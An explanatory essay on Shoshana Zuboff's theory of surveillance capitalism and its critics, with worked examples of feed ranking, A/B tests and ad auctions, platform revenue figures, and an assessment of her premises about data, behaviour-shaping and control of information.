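# Surveillance Capitalism: Zuboff's Account of Platform Power over Information, and Its Critics

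## How platforms rank content and sell advertising

Surveillance capitalism is a business model in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict what those people will do next, and make money from the predictions. Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School and author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), popularized the term. She argues that this business has given companies such as Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) the means and the motive to shape what people see, do and come to value. Her critics dispute whether this is a new kind of capitalism, whether the companies' power comes from data or from monopoly, whether the predictions are accurate enough to influence anyone's behavior, and whether free services in exchange for advertising are a bad deal.

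Platforms are online services that host or index other people's content and decide which of it each user sees. A platform's owner is the company, or the person who controls the company, with the final say over how the platform ranks and removes content. Much of the dispute is about two systems that owners operate, one that orders posts, videos or search results and one that picks the advertisements shown among them. Both systems depend on predictions about individual people, and their basic workings are simple enough to illustrate with small numbers.

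### Behavioural data

Behavioural data are records of what people do, such as clicks, searches, pauses, purchases and movements. Much of this data comes from simply running the service, since a search engine has to receive a query to answer it and a video site has to receive a request to send the right video. A platform can also keep data it doesn't need to fulfil the request, such as which result the user skipped, how long she hesitated and when she stopped watching. Zuboff calls the data that a company uses for purposes beyond improving the service "behavioural surplus".

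Platforms also collect data on sites they do not own. A shop that advertises on Facebook places a small piece of Meta's code on its own pages to learn whether its ads lead to sales. When a customer reaches the checkout, the code notifies Meta, which tries to match the customer to an account. Google has a similar presence on the sites and apps that sell advertising space through it, which its parent company, Alphabet, calls the Google Network. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) reported $7.3 billion in revenue from this network, about 9% of its advertising total. Other companies partly control this supply of data. Alongside its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) listed among its business risks its "dependency on data signals and mobile operating systems" that it does not control.

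Data brokers gather and sell records about people who have mostly never dealt with them. The Flaw's *Data Sprawl and the Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2026) describes brokers who combine data from phones, cars and household appliances with public sources such as voter registration records. They sell some of the results as ready-made marketing lists, and predatory lenders have bought lists with titles like "Bad Credit: Card Declines" and "Suffering Seniors". Brokers often answer that their data is anonymous, but they sell detailed files, and the article cites an estimate that 15 demographic attributes are enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans.

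An advertiser on Google or Facebook ordinarily describes the people it wants to reach, or just the result it wants, and the platform does the matching and keeps the records. A data broker, by contrast, gives its customer the list. The platform sells the chance to show an ad to someone it has judged likely to respond, so the common complaint that companies "sell our data" describes brokers well but platforms only loosely.

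### Ranking a feed

Facebook and YouTube have far more content than they can show a user at once, so they have to choose what to put first. Engagement is the industry's word for measurable reactions to content, such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement ranking orders content by how much engagement the platform predicts it will get from a given user.

The procedure runs roughly as follows. The platform assembles a pool of candidate posts. A statistical model, trained on past behavioural data, estimates how likely this particular user is to react to each post in each of several ways. The platform multiplies every probability by a weight, which is a number expressing how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results:

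score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The post with the highest score goes first.

Suppose a model predicts that a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it, and a 0.05 chance of liking post B and a 0.04 chance of commenting on it. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so A ranks first. If the platform's owner raises the weight on comments to 15, A scores 0.10 + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65, so B ranks first. Any comment weight above about 1.7 puts B first.

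Both calculations used the same posts, user and predictions, so whoever chooses the weights determines the order. Data alone therefore doesn't explain the power of platforms, because more data makes the predicted probabilities more accurate but doesn't set the weights.

An owner might favour comments because it believes they show a conversation people value, or because users who receive comments come back to read them. But the formula counts an insult the same as any other comment unless the platform adds a separate prediction to tell them apart. Working systems have many more terms than this formula, some with negative weights for reactions such as hiding or reporting a post, and Facebook has at times given a comment far more weight than a like. The terms need not measure engagement. An owner could give weight to users' survey answers about what they were glad to have seen, or to a rating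 of a source's reliability, if it had such a rating and was willing to use it.

### A/B tests

To find out what a change in the weights does, platforms run randomised experiments called A/B tests, in which they assign users by chance to one of two versions of the service and compare what they do. Suppose a platform takes two million users, leaves the comment weight at 1 for half of them, and raises it to 15 for the rest. After two weeks, the first group averages 30 minutes a day on the service and the second 31. Because the platform assigned users at random, the groups should have started out alike in age, politics, free time and everything else, apart from random differences that shrink as the groups grow. With a million people in each group, a one-minute gap is very unlikely to be luck, so the platform can conclude that the new weight caused it.

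Experiments let a company learn what influences people without a theory of why, and the people being tested seldom know it. In *Big Other*, Zuboff (2015) emphasised that Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had listed "continuous experiments" among four uses of computer-mediated transactions. The others were data extraction and analysis, new kinds of contract that better monitoring makes possible, and personalisation.

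Such tests have limits, which affect what a platform owner can be said to know. A two-week test measures only the effects that appear within two weeks. It also covers only the outcomes someone chose to record, so a change that increases viewing time but makes people more irritable will look like a success if nobody asked about their mood. On a social network, the groups also influence each other. If half the users start writing more comments, the other half will read some of them, so the test no longer compares users exposed to the change with users who weren't.

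### The advertising auction

In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet divides its advertising into two kinds. Brand advertising aims to make people aware of a product and well disposed to it, while performance advertising aims for a measurable response, such as a click. Alphabet books brand revenue when an ad appears or a user views it, but books performance revenue only when a user engages with the ad. A performance ad that everyone ignores therefore earns nothing, however much the advertiser bid per click, and a platform that ranked ads by bid alone would fill its best space with such ads.

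Advertisers bid what a result is worth to them, and the platform multiplies each bid by its estimate of how often showing the ad will produce that result. The product is what showing the ad is worth. Platforms run this auction in a fraction of a second, each time an ad space becomes available.

Suppose two advertisers want purchases. The first bids $10 per purchase, and the platform predicts two purchases for every thousand times it shows the ad. The second bids $4, and the platform predicts four purchases per thousand showings.

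| Advertiser | Bid per purchase | Predicted purchases per showing | Worth of 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | 0.002 | $20 |
| Second | $4 | 0.004 | $16 |
| Second, with better data | $4 | 0.006 | $24 |

At the start the first advertiser wins, $20 to $16. Then the platform obtains better data about who buys the second advertiser's product and can pick out people who buy at a rate of 0.006. The same $4 bid is now worth $24 per thousand showings, and it wins. (The tipping point is a rate of 0.005, at which the two bids tie.)

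Who gains depends on the pricing rule. In many such auctions, the winner pays only about as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. Under that rule, the platform's income from a thousand showings rises from $16 to $20, though neither advertiser has raised its bid. The second advertiser also gains, because it pays $20 for an expected six purchases, or about $3.33 each, when it was willing to pay $4. The first advertiser loses the space. The calculation includes the viewer only as a probability of buying, and the viewer may or may not be better off for seeing the second ad.

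Real auctions are more complicated. Google and Meta both adjust for ad quality, and better data might have raised the first advertiser's rate as well. The platform also predicts who is likely to buy, while the advertiser would like to know whether the ad caused the purchase, since some of the people most likely to buy would have done so without seeing it.

Still, the example shows why a platform funded by advertising benefits from both kinds of prediction. Ranking that holds people's attention creates more chances to show an ad, and better forecasts of who will respond make each chance worth more. The companies report their growth in similar terms, as changes in volume and price. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for the average ad, which together account for nearly all of the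 26% growth. For Google's search business, Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's filing that users clicked on 8% more ads and that each click cost advertisers 4% more. These price increases are not a reliable measure of better prediction, because prices also rise when more advertisers compete for the same space.

### How much of the revenue is advertising

Meta earned 97.6% of its 2025 revenue from advertising, or $196.2 billion of $201.0 billion (Meta, 2026). The share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, when EconoTimes reported advertising revenue of $63.06 billion out of $64.60 billion.

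Alphabet's dependence on advertising is smaller and shrinking. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $81.6 billion of Alphabet's $119.8 billion in revenue, or 68%. Over the first half of the year the share was 69%, down from 74% in the first half of 2025. Advertising revenue grew by about 15% between the two periods, but Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and software, grew much faster. It continued to do so in the third quarter. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives cloud revenue of $30.7 billion for that quarter, up 103% from a year earlier.

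These percentages are upper limits on the share of each company's income that could come from predicting behaviour, and Google's true share may be well below its limit. More than three-quarters of its advertising revenue comes from the category it calls "Google Search & other", and Google can choose a search ad largely from the query. Someone who types "emergency plumber" has told Google what she wants, so it hardly needs her history to choose an ad, though past behaviour still helps it estimate which plumber's ad people will click on. A Facebook user scrolling through pictures of her friends' children has not said what she wants, so the platform has to infer nearly all of it. Zuboff's leading example has always been Google, but Meta is a purer case of a business that earns its income from predicting behaviour, at least judging by the two companies' accounts.

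### The history of the term

Zuboff had been writing about computers and surveillance for decades before she called her subject surveillance capitalism. According to New Left Review, she studied at Harvard with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who sought to explain and manage behaviour through rewards. Her first well-known book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), described American workplaces as computers arrived. She observed that the computers did some of the work and also produced a running record of it, which managers could use to watch the workers. In 2013, the year Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the American government's electronic surveillance, she began a series of essays for the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* about the power of the internet companies.

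The phrase "surveillance capitalism" appeared in the summer of 2014 as the title of an issue of *Monthly Review*, a socialist magazine in New York, and of that issue's lead article. In *Surveillance Capitalism*, Foster and McChesney (2014) used it more broadly than Zuboff does, to describe a complex in which corporations, advertisers and the military had grown together since the Second World War. The magazine's editors later wrote that the term originated in their pages and that Zuboff took it up the following year "without attribution" (Monthly Review, 2018). Her newspaper series began before their issue, but that does not show that she had the phrase first.

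Zuboff published her own academic account in April 2015 in *Big Other*, which presents surveillance capitalism as a new "logic of accumulation", roughly a new way for firms to turn a resource into profit. She compared Google's role in it to that of General Motors in the era of the large managed corporation. The term reached the wider public in 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Monthly Review remarked that articles on surveillance capitalism were "suddenly everywhere". Zuboff's 2019 book found readers well outside universities, including Barack Obama. Her meaning of the term, which is narrower than Foster and McChesney's and centres on the firm and the individual user, has since prevailed.

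## Zuboff's argument about data, prediction and behaviour

Zuboff's economic argument starts with Google's logs of what people searched for and clicked on. In its first years, Google treated these logs as waste and stored them carelessly. Its engineers then realised that they could use the logs to improve the search engine. If most people who type "jaguar" skip the first result and click on the third, for instance, the third probably belongs higher up. Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, calls this the "behavioural value reinvestment cycle", in which users produced data by searching and Google used all of the data's value to improve search for them. She does not object to this arrangement, but it left Google nothing to turn into revenue.

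### Behavioural surplus and prediction products

The dot-com crash ended investors' patience with popular websites that made no money. Google already sold some advertising, but advertisers chose which search terms their ads would appear beside. Under pressure from investors, Google began matching ads to searches itself, using its logs to predict which ads people would click on. Later it used what it knew about the individual user as well as the words of the query. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, a review of Zuboff's book, notes that she traces the birth of surveillance capitalism to a patent Google filed in 2003, "Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising".

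Data that had once served only to improve searches now served advertisers too, which made it behavioural surplus. A single click can do both jobs. (Some critics object to calling this a surplus at all.)

Google's revenue rose about 37-fold, from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and Zuboff attributes the growth to behavioural surplus. The figures show that the new advertising system worked, but not how much of the growth came from knowing about users, since the number of people online was also rising fast and Google can often choose an ad from the query alone.

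Once the surplus was valuable, Google had a reason to seek more of it, and Zuboff argues that it did so by taking data first and answering objections later. Her main example in *Big Other* is Street View. Google began photographing the world's streets for it in 2007 without asking the residents, and some of the cars also collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. Google eventually settled an American case over the Wi-Fi data for $7 million, an amount it earned from advertising in little more than an hour in 2013, by Zuboff's figures.

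Zuboff describes the next stage as a kind of manufacturing. Machine learning is the factory that turns behavioural surplus, the raw material, into "prediction products", which are forecasts of what someone will do now, soon or later. Businesses buy these forecasts. On this account, users of a free service are the source of the raw material, not "the product", as the old saying has it. The account also explains how a Google chairman could truthfully say that the company didn't sell people's data, which puzzled Zuboff when she heard it in 2012. A company that makes its money from predictions would be foolish to sell the data it bases them on, she told The Intercept in *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice*.

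Zuboff calls the markets where businesses buy predictions "behavioural futures markets", after the markets where traders agree today on a price for next season's wheat. The analogy is loose, since an advertiser in Google's auction buys ad space that is available immediately. But the advertiser is still betting on a forecast of what a stranger will do, and Zuboff thinks this trade has spread well beyond advertising, to insurers, shops, carmakers and anyone else who profits from knowing what people will do next.

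Zuboff places this argument in a longer history drawn from Karl Polanyi, a historian of the market economy. Polanyi argued in 1944 that industrial capitalism depended on treating as goods three things that nobody had made to be sold: human life became labour, nature became land, and exchange became money. Zuboff adds a fourth, human experience, which becomes behavioural data. Polanyi believed that markets in the first three would have destroyed people and nature without laws to restrain them, and Zuboff expects the fourth to need its own laws.

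### Why competition leads from watching to intervening

Zuboff argues that competition between sellers of predictions pushes them through three stages, which she calls economies of scale, scope and action. This claim takes her argument beyond the privacy concerns that would arise if companies only predicted clicks from search logs.

Scale comes first because machine learning generally improves with more examples. A company with more data makes better predictions, earns more from them, and can afford to collect still more. Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* illustrates this scale with Facebook's own description of its prediction system, which took in trillions of data points a day and made more than six million predictions a second.

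More of the same data eventually stops helping much, so companies look for different kinds, which Zuboff calls scope. They can follow people away from their screens, into the car, the kitchen and the street, or learn more about what they are like by analysing their voices, faces and moods. Zuboff sees the spread of "smart" products as part of this search. When Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, orders a pizza or turns on the lights, it also gives Amazon a record of how a household lives.

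Action is the last stage and the most important one to Zuboff. She writes that companies learned their forecasts came true most reliably when they shaped the behaviour themselves.

The auction in the previous section shows the incentive, though it works a little differently from Zuboff's account. The advertiser pays for purchases, and certainty has little to do with it. The second advertiser bid $4 per purchase, and better data let the platform find people who bought at a rate of 0.006, which made a thousand showings worth $24. Suppose a countdown clock beside the offer raises the rate among those same people to 0.010, making a thousand showings worth $40. The extra $16 comes from changing what people do, and the platform needs no new data about them to earn it. Yet their behaviour has not become more predictable. Someone who bet against every purchase would have been right 99.4% of the time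 before the clock appeared and 99% afterwards.

Zuboff's example of "loyalty prediction" supports the same point. A leaked Facebook document from 2018 described a service that identified customers "at risk" of switching to another brand, so that their current brand could advertise to them before they switched. If the ads work, those customers stay and the prediction is wrong. The brand has bought a chance to change what customers do, and the accuracy of the prediction matters to it only as a guide to where to spend its money. This correction probably makes her argument stronger, because a company paid by results has a motive to shape behaviour even when it cannot come close to guaranteeing the outcome.

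### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Zuboff distinguishes three techniques for shaping behaviour, based on interviews with engineers and data scientists. Tuning adjusts small cues that people often don't notice, such as a phrase in a news feed or a "buy" button that appears at the end of a run, when the runner feels good. Herding rearranges a person's surroundings so that some options become harder or disappear, as when a lender remotely disables the car of someone who has missed a payment. Conditioning rewards the behaviour a company wants and sometimes penalises other behaviour. One software engineer told her that his company identified good and bad behaviours and designed "data pellets" to encourage the good ones. The term refers to the food pellets that rewarded animals in B. F. Skinner's laboratory.

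*Pokémon Go*, a phone game released in 2016, combined all three. Players walked around streets looking for cartoon creatures that the game placed on a map. The project began inside Google under John Hanke, who had run its mapping operations, and Google remained a principal investor after spinning off Hanke's company, Niantic Labs. Businesses including McDonald's and Starbucks could pay Niantic for visits from players, known in the trade as "footfall", much as an advertiser pays Google for clicks.

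Niantic herded players by deciding where to put creatures and supplies, so it could make particular street corners worth visiting. The reward of catching a creature conditioned players to go out again, and cues on the phone and comparisons with other players tuned their behaviour. Zuboff concludes that families who thought they were playing a game were pieces in another one, whose customers were the restaurants and shops.

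The example is good evidence that a company can move large numbers of people around a city and charge for it. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Players knew they were following the game's directions, even if many didn't know that a restaurant had paid for their visit. Niantic also didn't need a detailed profile of anyone to draw a crowd, since a rare creature outside a café attracts players of every personality. Zuboff says that Niantic used its large stores of player data to apply the rewards, but it is hard to tell from the crowds alone how much the data added.

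Closer to her main concern is a Facebook document from 2017, which *The Australian* newspaper obtained. Two of the company's executives had written it for advertisers, and it covered 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and so when they might need a confidence boost. Here the data would do real work, because the aim is to find the moment at which a particular person is easiest to persuade. Facebook denied that it targeted people in this way. Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager there, replied that such targeting was routine and the denial a lie. The document is evidence of what Facebook told advertisers it knew. It doesn't establish that ads timed to a low mood sold more, and the same gap between a sales pitch and a measured result affects many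 of Zuboff's interviews. (She also relies on Facebook's published experiments on voting and emotion, which did measure effects.)

### Varian's four uses and the Big Other

Zuboff had worked out much of this argument in 2015 from two articles by Google's Hal Varian, which she read in a way he did not intend. Varian argued that when a transaction goes through a computer, the computer can record the details, and that these records have four valuable uses. Zuboff accepted most of his description but took each use as evidence of a new kind of power.

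- *Data extraction and analysis.* Varian meant the ordinary work of learning from large datasets. Zuboff seized on the word "extraction", which describes taking something without a relationship to the person it comes from. The data travel from users to the company, and users never see what it has learned.

- *New contracts through better monitoring.* If a borrower stops paying for a car, Varian wrote, the lender can instruct the car not to start and to report where it is. He pointed out that this makes possible deals that were previously not feasible, and a lender who can recover a car cheaply may indeed lend to someone it would otherwise refuse. Zuboff calls the result an "un-contract". An ordinary contract is a promise between people who may fail to keep it, and who then have to talk, compromise or go to court. The disabled car leaves nothing to discuss, even if the borrower needs it to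 get to a job interview. She draws here on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom making promises was how free people lived with an uncertain future.

- *Personalisation.* Google wanted to tell people what they needed before they asked. Varian compared this to confiding in a doctor or lawyer, which people do because they get something in return. Zuboff replied that doctors and lawyers answer to professional bodies and the law and lose their living if nobody trusts them, and that Google in 2015 faced nothing comparable.

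- *Continuous experiments.* Varian recommended experiments because large datasets reveal correlations but not causes. For Zuboff this was the most telling of the four, since a company that knows what causes a behaviour knows how to produce it.

Zuboff called the network of connected devices and services that records everyday life, modifies it and makes money from it the "Big Other". She chose the name to contrast with George Orwell's Big Brother, who stood for a single centre of command. It also replaces an image from her earlier work, the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any cell and the inmates never knew when. Prisoners in a panopticon behave well because they might be watched, and they can stop when they leave the building. Zuboff argues that people cannot leave the Big Other, and that because it adjusts their behaviour directly, they can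 conform without deciding to or even realising that they have.

Parts of this picture were predictions when Zuboff wrote them. For example, she described an insurance company that might lock a customer's fridge to keep him from the ice cream. The argument of *Big Other* is best read as a claim about where the incentives lead.

### Instrumentarian power and the debt to Skinner

In her 2019 work Zuboff called the power exercised through the Big Other instrumentarian power. It involves observing and adjusting behaviour through digital devices, for the profit of whoever controls them. She chose a new term because she thinks the usual comparison with totalitarianism makes people look for the wrong dangers. Totalitarian governments used terror and wanted their subjects to believe, whereas those who hold instrumentarian power use cues and rewards and don't care what anyone believes, an attitude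 she calls radical indifference. This power "arrives with a cappuccino, not a gun", so people watching for violence may not notice that they have lost anything.

Zuboff traces the ideas behind this power to Skinner, her old teacher. Skinner held that an action seems free only until someone finds its causes, and that a science of behaviour could replace the disorder of individual freedom with a planned society. He lacked the means to observe and reward a whole population, which phones and sensors now provide. Zuboff sees his programme continued in the work of Alex Pentland, an MIT data scientist who published an essay called "The Death of Individuality" in 2014. She also notes that a Senate committee in the 1970s examined federal funding for behaviour modification and condemned the practice as a threat to democracy. Private companies, she says, have since revived it without such oversight.

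The Nation doubts that Zuboff's theory needs to draw on Skinner. It points out that most people in Silicon Valley have no plan to re-engineer society and want only to make money from advertising and protect their political interests. That seems right about their motives, but Zuboff's economic argument doesn't depend on them. If shaping behaviour is profitable, companies will learn to do it whether or not anyone there has read Skinner. The criticism does weaken her suggestion that they are carrying out a project for society as a whole.

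### The right to the future tense

Zuboff argues that instrumentarian power threatens a right so basic that nobody had needed to name it. She calls it the right to the future tense, meaning the right to decide what one wants one's future to be and to act to bring it about. Using Data's *Not a citizenry (The Age of Surveillance Capitalism)* includes a passage from her book that connects this right to promising. A woman who says "I will be there on Friday" is treating the future as partly hers to decide. She may fail to turn up, but for Zuboff that uncertainty comes with having a will. A company that arranges her Friday for its own purposes has taken some of that future from her, even if she enjoys the day.

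Every advertisement, and every friend's advice, is an attempt to change what someone will do, so the right needs a limit. *Caveat Usor* bases that limit on whether people are aware of the influence. Citing research on persuasion, Zuboff argues that people resist influence mainly by thinking ahead about the consequences of their actions, which they can't do when the influence is designed to escape their notice. This standard would rule out hidden tuning but allow billboards. In interviews she goes further. When The Intercept asked whether any form of online advertising could respect people's rights, she compared the question to negotiating how many hours a day a seven-year-old may work in a factory.

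The comparison makes sense only because of Zuboff's second moral argument, that companies had no right to take private experience as free raw material. She therefore considers it "almost secondary" whether their conclusions about people are right. She did not reassure an interviewer who had found that Facebook's list of his interests was full of mistakes.

### Ford, General Motors and the missing customers

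Earlier capitalists also had great power over people's lives, but Zuboff expects worse from surveillance capitalists because the earlier ones needed the public. In 1914 Henry Ford began paying workers five dollars a day, and she treats this as the emblem of a system in which companies depended on ordinary people to make their goods and to buy them. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, she adds that this dependence helped democracy. British elites in the nineteenth century had reason to concede the vote, because crushing popular demands would have wrecked the economy that made them rich.

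Google and Facebook, in her account, need the public in neither role. Their customers are other businesses, and their workforces are small. The figures she gives for employment and stock-market value are these, with the last column calculated from them:

| Company | Year | Employees | Market value | Value per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 1965 | 735,000 | $225 billion | $0.3 million |
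| Google | 2016 | up to 75,000 | $532 billion | $7 million or more |
| Facebook | 2016 | up to 18,000 | $332 billion | $18 million or more |

General Motors employed more people during the Great Depression than either Google or Facebook did at its height. Zuboff adds that Ford itself wanted to earn money from personal data. In 2018 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, spoke of doing so with data from 100 million people in Ford vehicles, combined with the information Ford's lending business already held about their jobs, incomes and marriages.

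The employment figures are striking, but they don't support so strong a conclusion. Advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend, so a company funded by advertising still depends indirectly on the public's wages. It also depends on the public's attention, and would have nothing to sell if people left. Zuboff replies to the second point that people can't really leave, because ordinary life now depends on these services. When Facebook went down for a few hours in 2014, some Americans called 911. She therefore doesn't count continued use as consent, and cites a 2015 survey in which 91% of respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair trade for the secret collection of their data. In the same survey, a much smaller majority, 55%, said that improved services were not a fair exchange. The Nation questions whether the earlier bargain was ever as kind as Zuboff remembers, especially to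 the workers and minorities whom employers and governments have always watched.

### The premises

In *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2020) reprints the eight-part definition that opens her book. She calls surveillance capitalism "a parasitic economic logic" and, in the last part, an overthrow of the people's sovereignty. Accepting the definition therefore means accepting her moral judgement too. The table separates the empirical claims from the choice of concepts and the moral judgements.

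| | Premise | Kind | What an objector would argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platforms collect far more behavioural data than they need to run and improve their services. | Factual | Most of the data does improve the service. |
| 2 | This data is a surplus taken from users, and the raw material of a new form of capitalism. | Conceptual | It is a by-product, or the price of a free service, and the capitalism is the old kind. |
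| 3 | The companies' profits come mainly from predictions made with this data. | Factual | They come from monopoly, or from queries that need little prediction. |
| 4 | Competition forces companies to collect ever more data, of ever more kinds. | Factual | Extra data soon adds little, or the companies face little competition. |
| 5 | Competition also pushes them to shape behaviour, because shaping it pays better than observing it. | Factual | Manipulation drives users and advertisers away. |
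| 6 | They can shape behaviour on a large scale without people noticing. | Factual | The measured effects are small. |
| 7 | This ability is a new kind of power, different from persuasion, monopoly and state coercion. | Conceptual | It is advertising with better tools. |
| 8 | The companies don't depend on the public as workers or customers, so the public has little hold over them. | Factual | They still need users, and users' spending. |
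| 9 | Nobody may take private experience as raw material without real consent. | Moral | People do consent, and gain by it. |
| 10 | People have a right to the future tense, and hidden shaping of their behaviour violates it. | Moral | Influence that leaves people better off, or free to refuse, wrongs no one. |

The premises don't all depend on one another. If premise 6 is false, companies may still want to control behaviour, but instrumentarian power is mostly an ambition and premise 10 applies to few actual violations. Premise 9 would still hold, since a company can wrong people by taking their data even if it then fails to do anything effective with it. A defender of the platforms who proves that targeted advertising barely works has therefore answered the more frightening half of Zuboff's argument, but must still explain why the companies were entitled to the data.

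## Zuboff's argument about control of information

Zuboff's later work is mainly about who may know what, which partly determines whether companies are entitled to data about people. In one of her examples, Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, had long since resolved the foreclosure of his home, but a Google search for his name still led to the notice. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in his position could require Google to remove such links. Google's Eric Schmidt complained that the court had struck the wrong balance between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. Zuboff answered in *Caveat Usor* that the case involved only one good, knowledge of a person's past, and that the court had moved some of it from Google to the person.

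She analyses the case with three questions: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. Before the ruling, anyone with a search engine could know about the foreclosure, and Google claimed the authority to decide that they should. Spain's data protection agency had ordered Google to remove the links, but Google was fighting the order in court. The ruling gave Costeja González a say, confirmed that he had a legal right to it, and left public institutions, not Google, to enforce that right. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) put another question before these three: what knowledge does anyone produce? She quotes a researcher who imagined a university asking how social media changes the way people think, and a social network asking whether people who post sad things use its product for longer. If the network holds the data and pays the researchers, they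 are more likely to answer the question about sad posts.

Zuboff calls entitlements of this kind "epistemic rights" and regards privacy as their result. People have privacy when they can choose what to disclose, to whom and for what purpose. This helps explain what Google had taken upon itself, but it doesn't resolve the conflict Schmidt described. A client deciding whether to hire Costeja González might want to know about the foreclosure, and the ruling made it harder to find out. Someone still has to weigh the client's interest against the lawyer's, even if both are claims on the same knowledge.

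Zuboff uses the term "epistemic inequality" for the gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. In a newspaper essay, she compared it to the extreme inequalities of knowledge before Gutenberg's printing press. Her complaint is about how much people know relative to others. Search engines have greatly increased what an ordinary person can learn about the world, but the companies that run them have learned far more about that person, who can't see what they know. She thinks unequal knowledge about people becomes unequal power over them, so the growth of public knowledge doesn't make up for the gap.

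### The four stages

The 2022 paper places these ideas in a four-stage history of surveillance capitalism. In each stage, companies develop a new economic operation, take over a power that Zuboff thinks belongs to democratic government or to individuals, and cause a new kind of harm.

| Stage | Economic operation | Power the companies take | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commodification of behaviour | Collecting behavioural data secretly and on a huge scale | Deciding who may know about a person's life | Loss of privacy, and epistemic chaos |
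| 2. Concentration of knowledge | Turning the data into knowledge with computing that few others can afford | Deciding what to find out and who learns it | Epistemic inequality |
| 3. Remote behavioural actuation | Using the knowledge to change what people do | Governing individual and collective behaviour | A public reality arranged for profit |
| 4. Systemic dominance | Using control of digital infrastructure to make governments comply | Setting the terms on which governments govern | Trust moves from society to the companies' systems |

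The order of the stages matters to Zuboff because each one supplies what the next needs. She therefore thinks lawmakers should target the data collection that led to disinformation, and that they are mistaken to treat disinformation as a separate problem with its own experts.

American law did little to prevent that collection. In 1997 the Clinton administration adopted the principle that the private sector should lead on the internet. By 2000 most members of the Federal Trade Commission had concluded that self-regulation was failing, and they proposed basic federal privacy protections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress lost interest in these protections, and the intelligence agencies wanted the data that the companies were gathering. Zuboff's emphasis on this alliance between the agencies and the companies brings her closer to Foster and McChesney, who had included the military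 in their account from the start.

Her figures for the present scale of collection come from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which studied the auctions that sell ad space across the web. These auctions send advertisers information about the person who is about to see the ad, which they use to decide what to bid. The council found in 2022 that the auctions exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. Google can truthfully deny that it sells its users' records, but it sent information about them to 4,698 firms in the United States through these auctions.

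For the second stage, Zuboff cites evidence about people as well as data. In 2016, 57% of new American computer science PhDs took jobs in industry and 11% became tenure-track academics. She adds that the big companies' scientists publish most research papers on artificial intelligence, and that these companies prefer secrecy. These two claims are consistent only if the companies publish their general methods but withhold what they learn about their users. Social media researchers, who have struggled to get data from Facebook, make roughly this complaint.

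Her main case for the third stage is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which held data on almost 200 million American voters. Britain's Channel 4 News found that the campaign had marked some of them for "deterrence", including 3.5 million Black citizens, and aimed Facebook ads at them to discourage them from voting for Hillary Clinton or from voting at all. Zuboff concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump". The campaign's files are good evidence of what it was trying to do, but the turnout figures she cites are weak support for her conclusion. Between 2012 and 2016, Black turnout fell by 5.3 percentage points in swing states, where the campaign concentrated its targeting, and by 4.3 points elsewhere. The difference of only one point suggests that most of the fall had other causes. One likely cause is that 2012 was a record year, with Barack Obama on the ballot.

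Zuboff bases the fourth stage on an episode from the pandemic. In April 2020, 130 European scientists were building a system to tell people when they had been near someone with COVID-19, and to share data with health authorities. A phone app for this has to keep using Bluetooth in the background, and Apple and Google control whether it can. The two companies introduced their own system, which kept the data on people's phones and didn't work with the Europeans' design. Governments had to adapt, and one European official told Zuboff that "the platforms are structuring our democracies."

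This shows that Apple and Google could overrule elected governments on a matter of public health. But they used that power to have less data collected, which fits poorly with the rest of Zuboff's theory. Many European privacy experts wanted the same design because they didn't trust governments with a central record of who had met whom. Zuboff answers that whoever owns the operating system can change the rules later, and that people who trust a company over their own state have no way to hold the company to account. The design also left health officials in the United States without the data to measure how well the apps worked.

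### The cycle of engagement, extraction, prediction and revenue

The part of Zuboff's theory most relevant to public information is a cycle that begins in the first stage and drives the others. Zuboff (2021) argued in the *New York Times* that Facebook and similar companies "control information flows" on which democracy depends, and in her 2022 paper she explains how she thinks they use that control.

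The cycle begins with engagement, when a user reacts to a post or merely lingers on it. The platform extracts behavioural data from the reaction, including details the user never meant to share. It uses the data to predict what this user and similar ones will do next, and earns revenue from advertisers with these predictions. The platform also uses them to choose what to show the user to get another reaction, and the cycle starts again.

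Zuboff dislikes the popular phrase "attention economy" for this business. It suggests that people can protect themselves by paying less attention, when much of the data comes from things they do without noticing. But attention earns money in its own right. A platform's advertising income is roughly

income = time users spend × ads shown per minute × price per ad

Suppose more engaging content raises the time people spend on a platform by 10%, and the additional data raises the price of an ad by 5%. Income rises by 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). If a law then stopped the platform from using the data to sell ads, it would lose the 5% price increase but still have the 10% gain as a reason to hold people's attention. Commercial television broadcasters had the same reason to hold their viewers, though they knew almost nothing about them as individuals. Data extraction strengthens this existing motive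 because behavioural data make a platform much better at holding people's attention.

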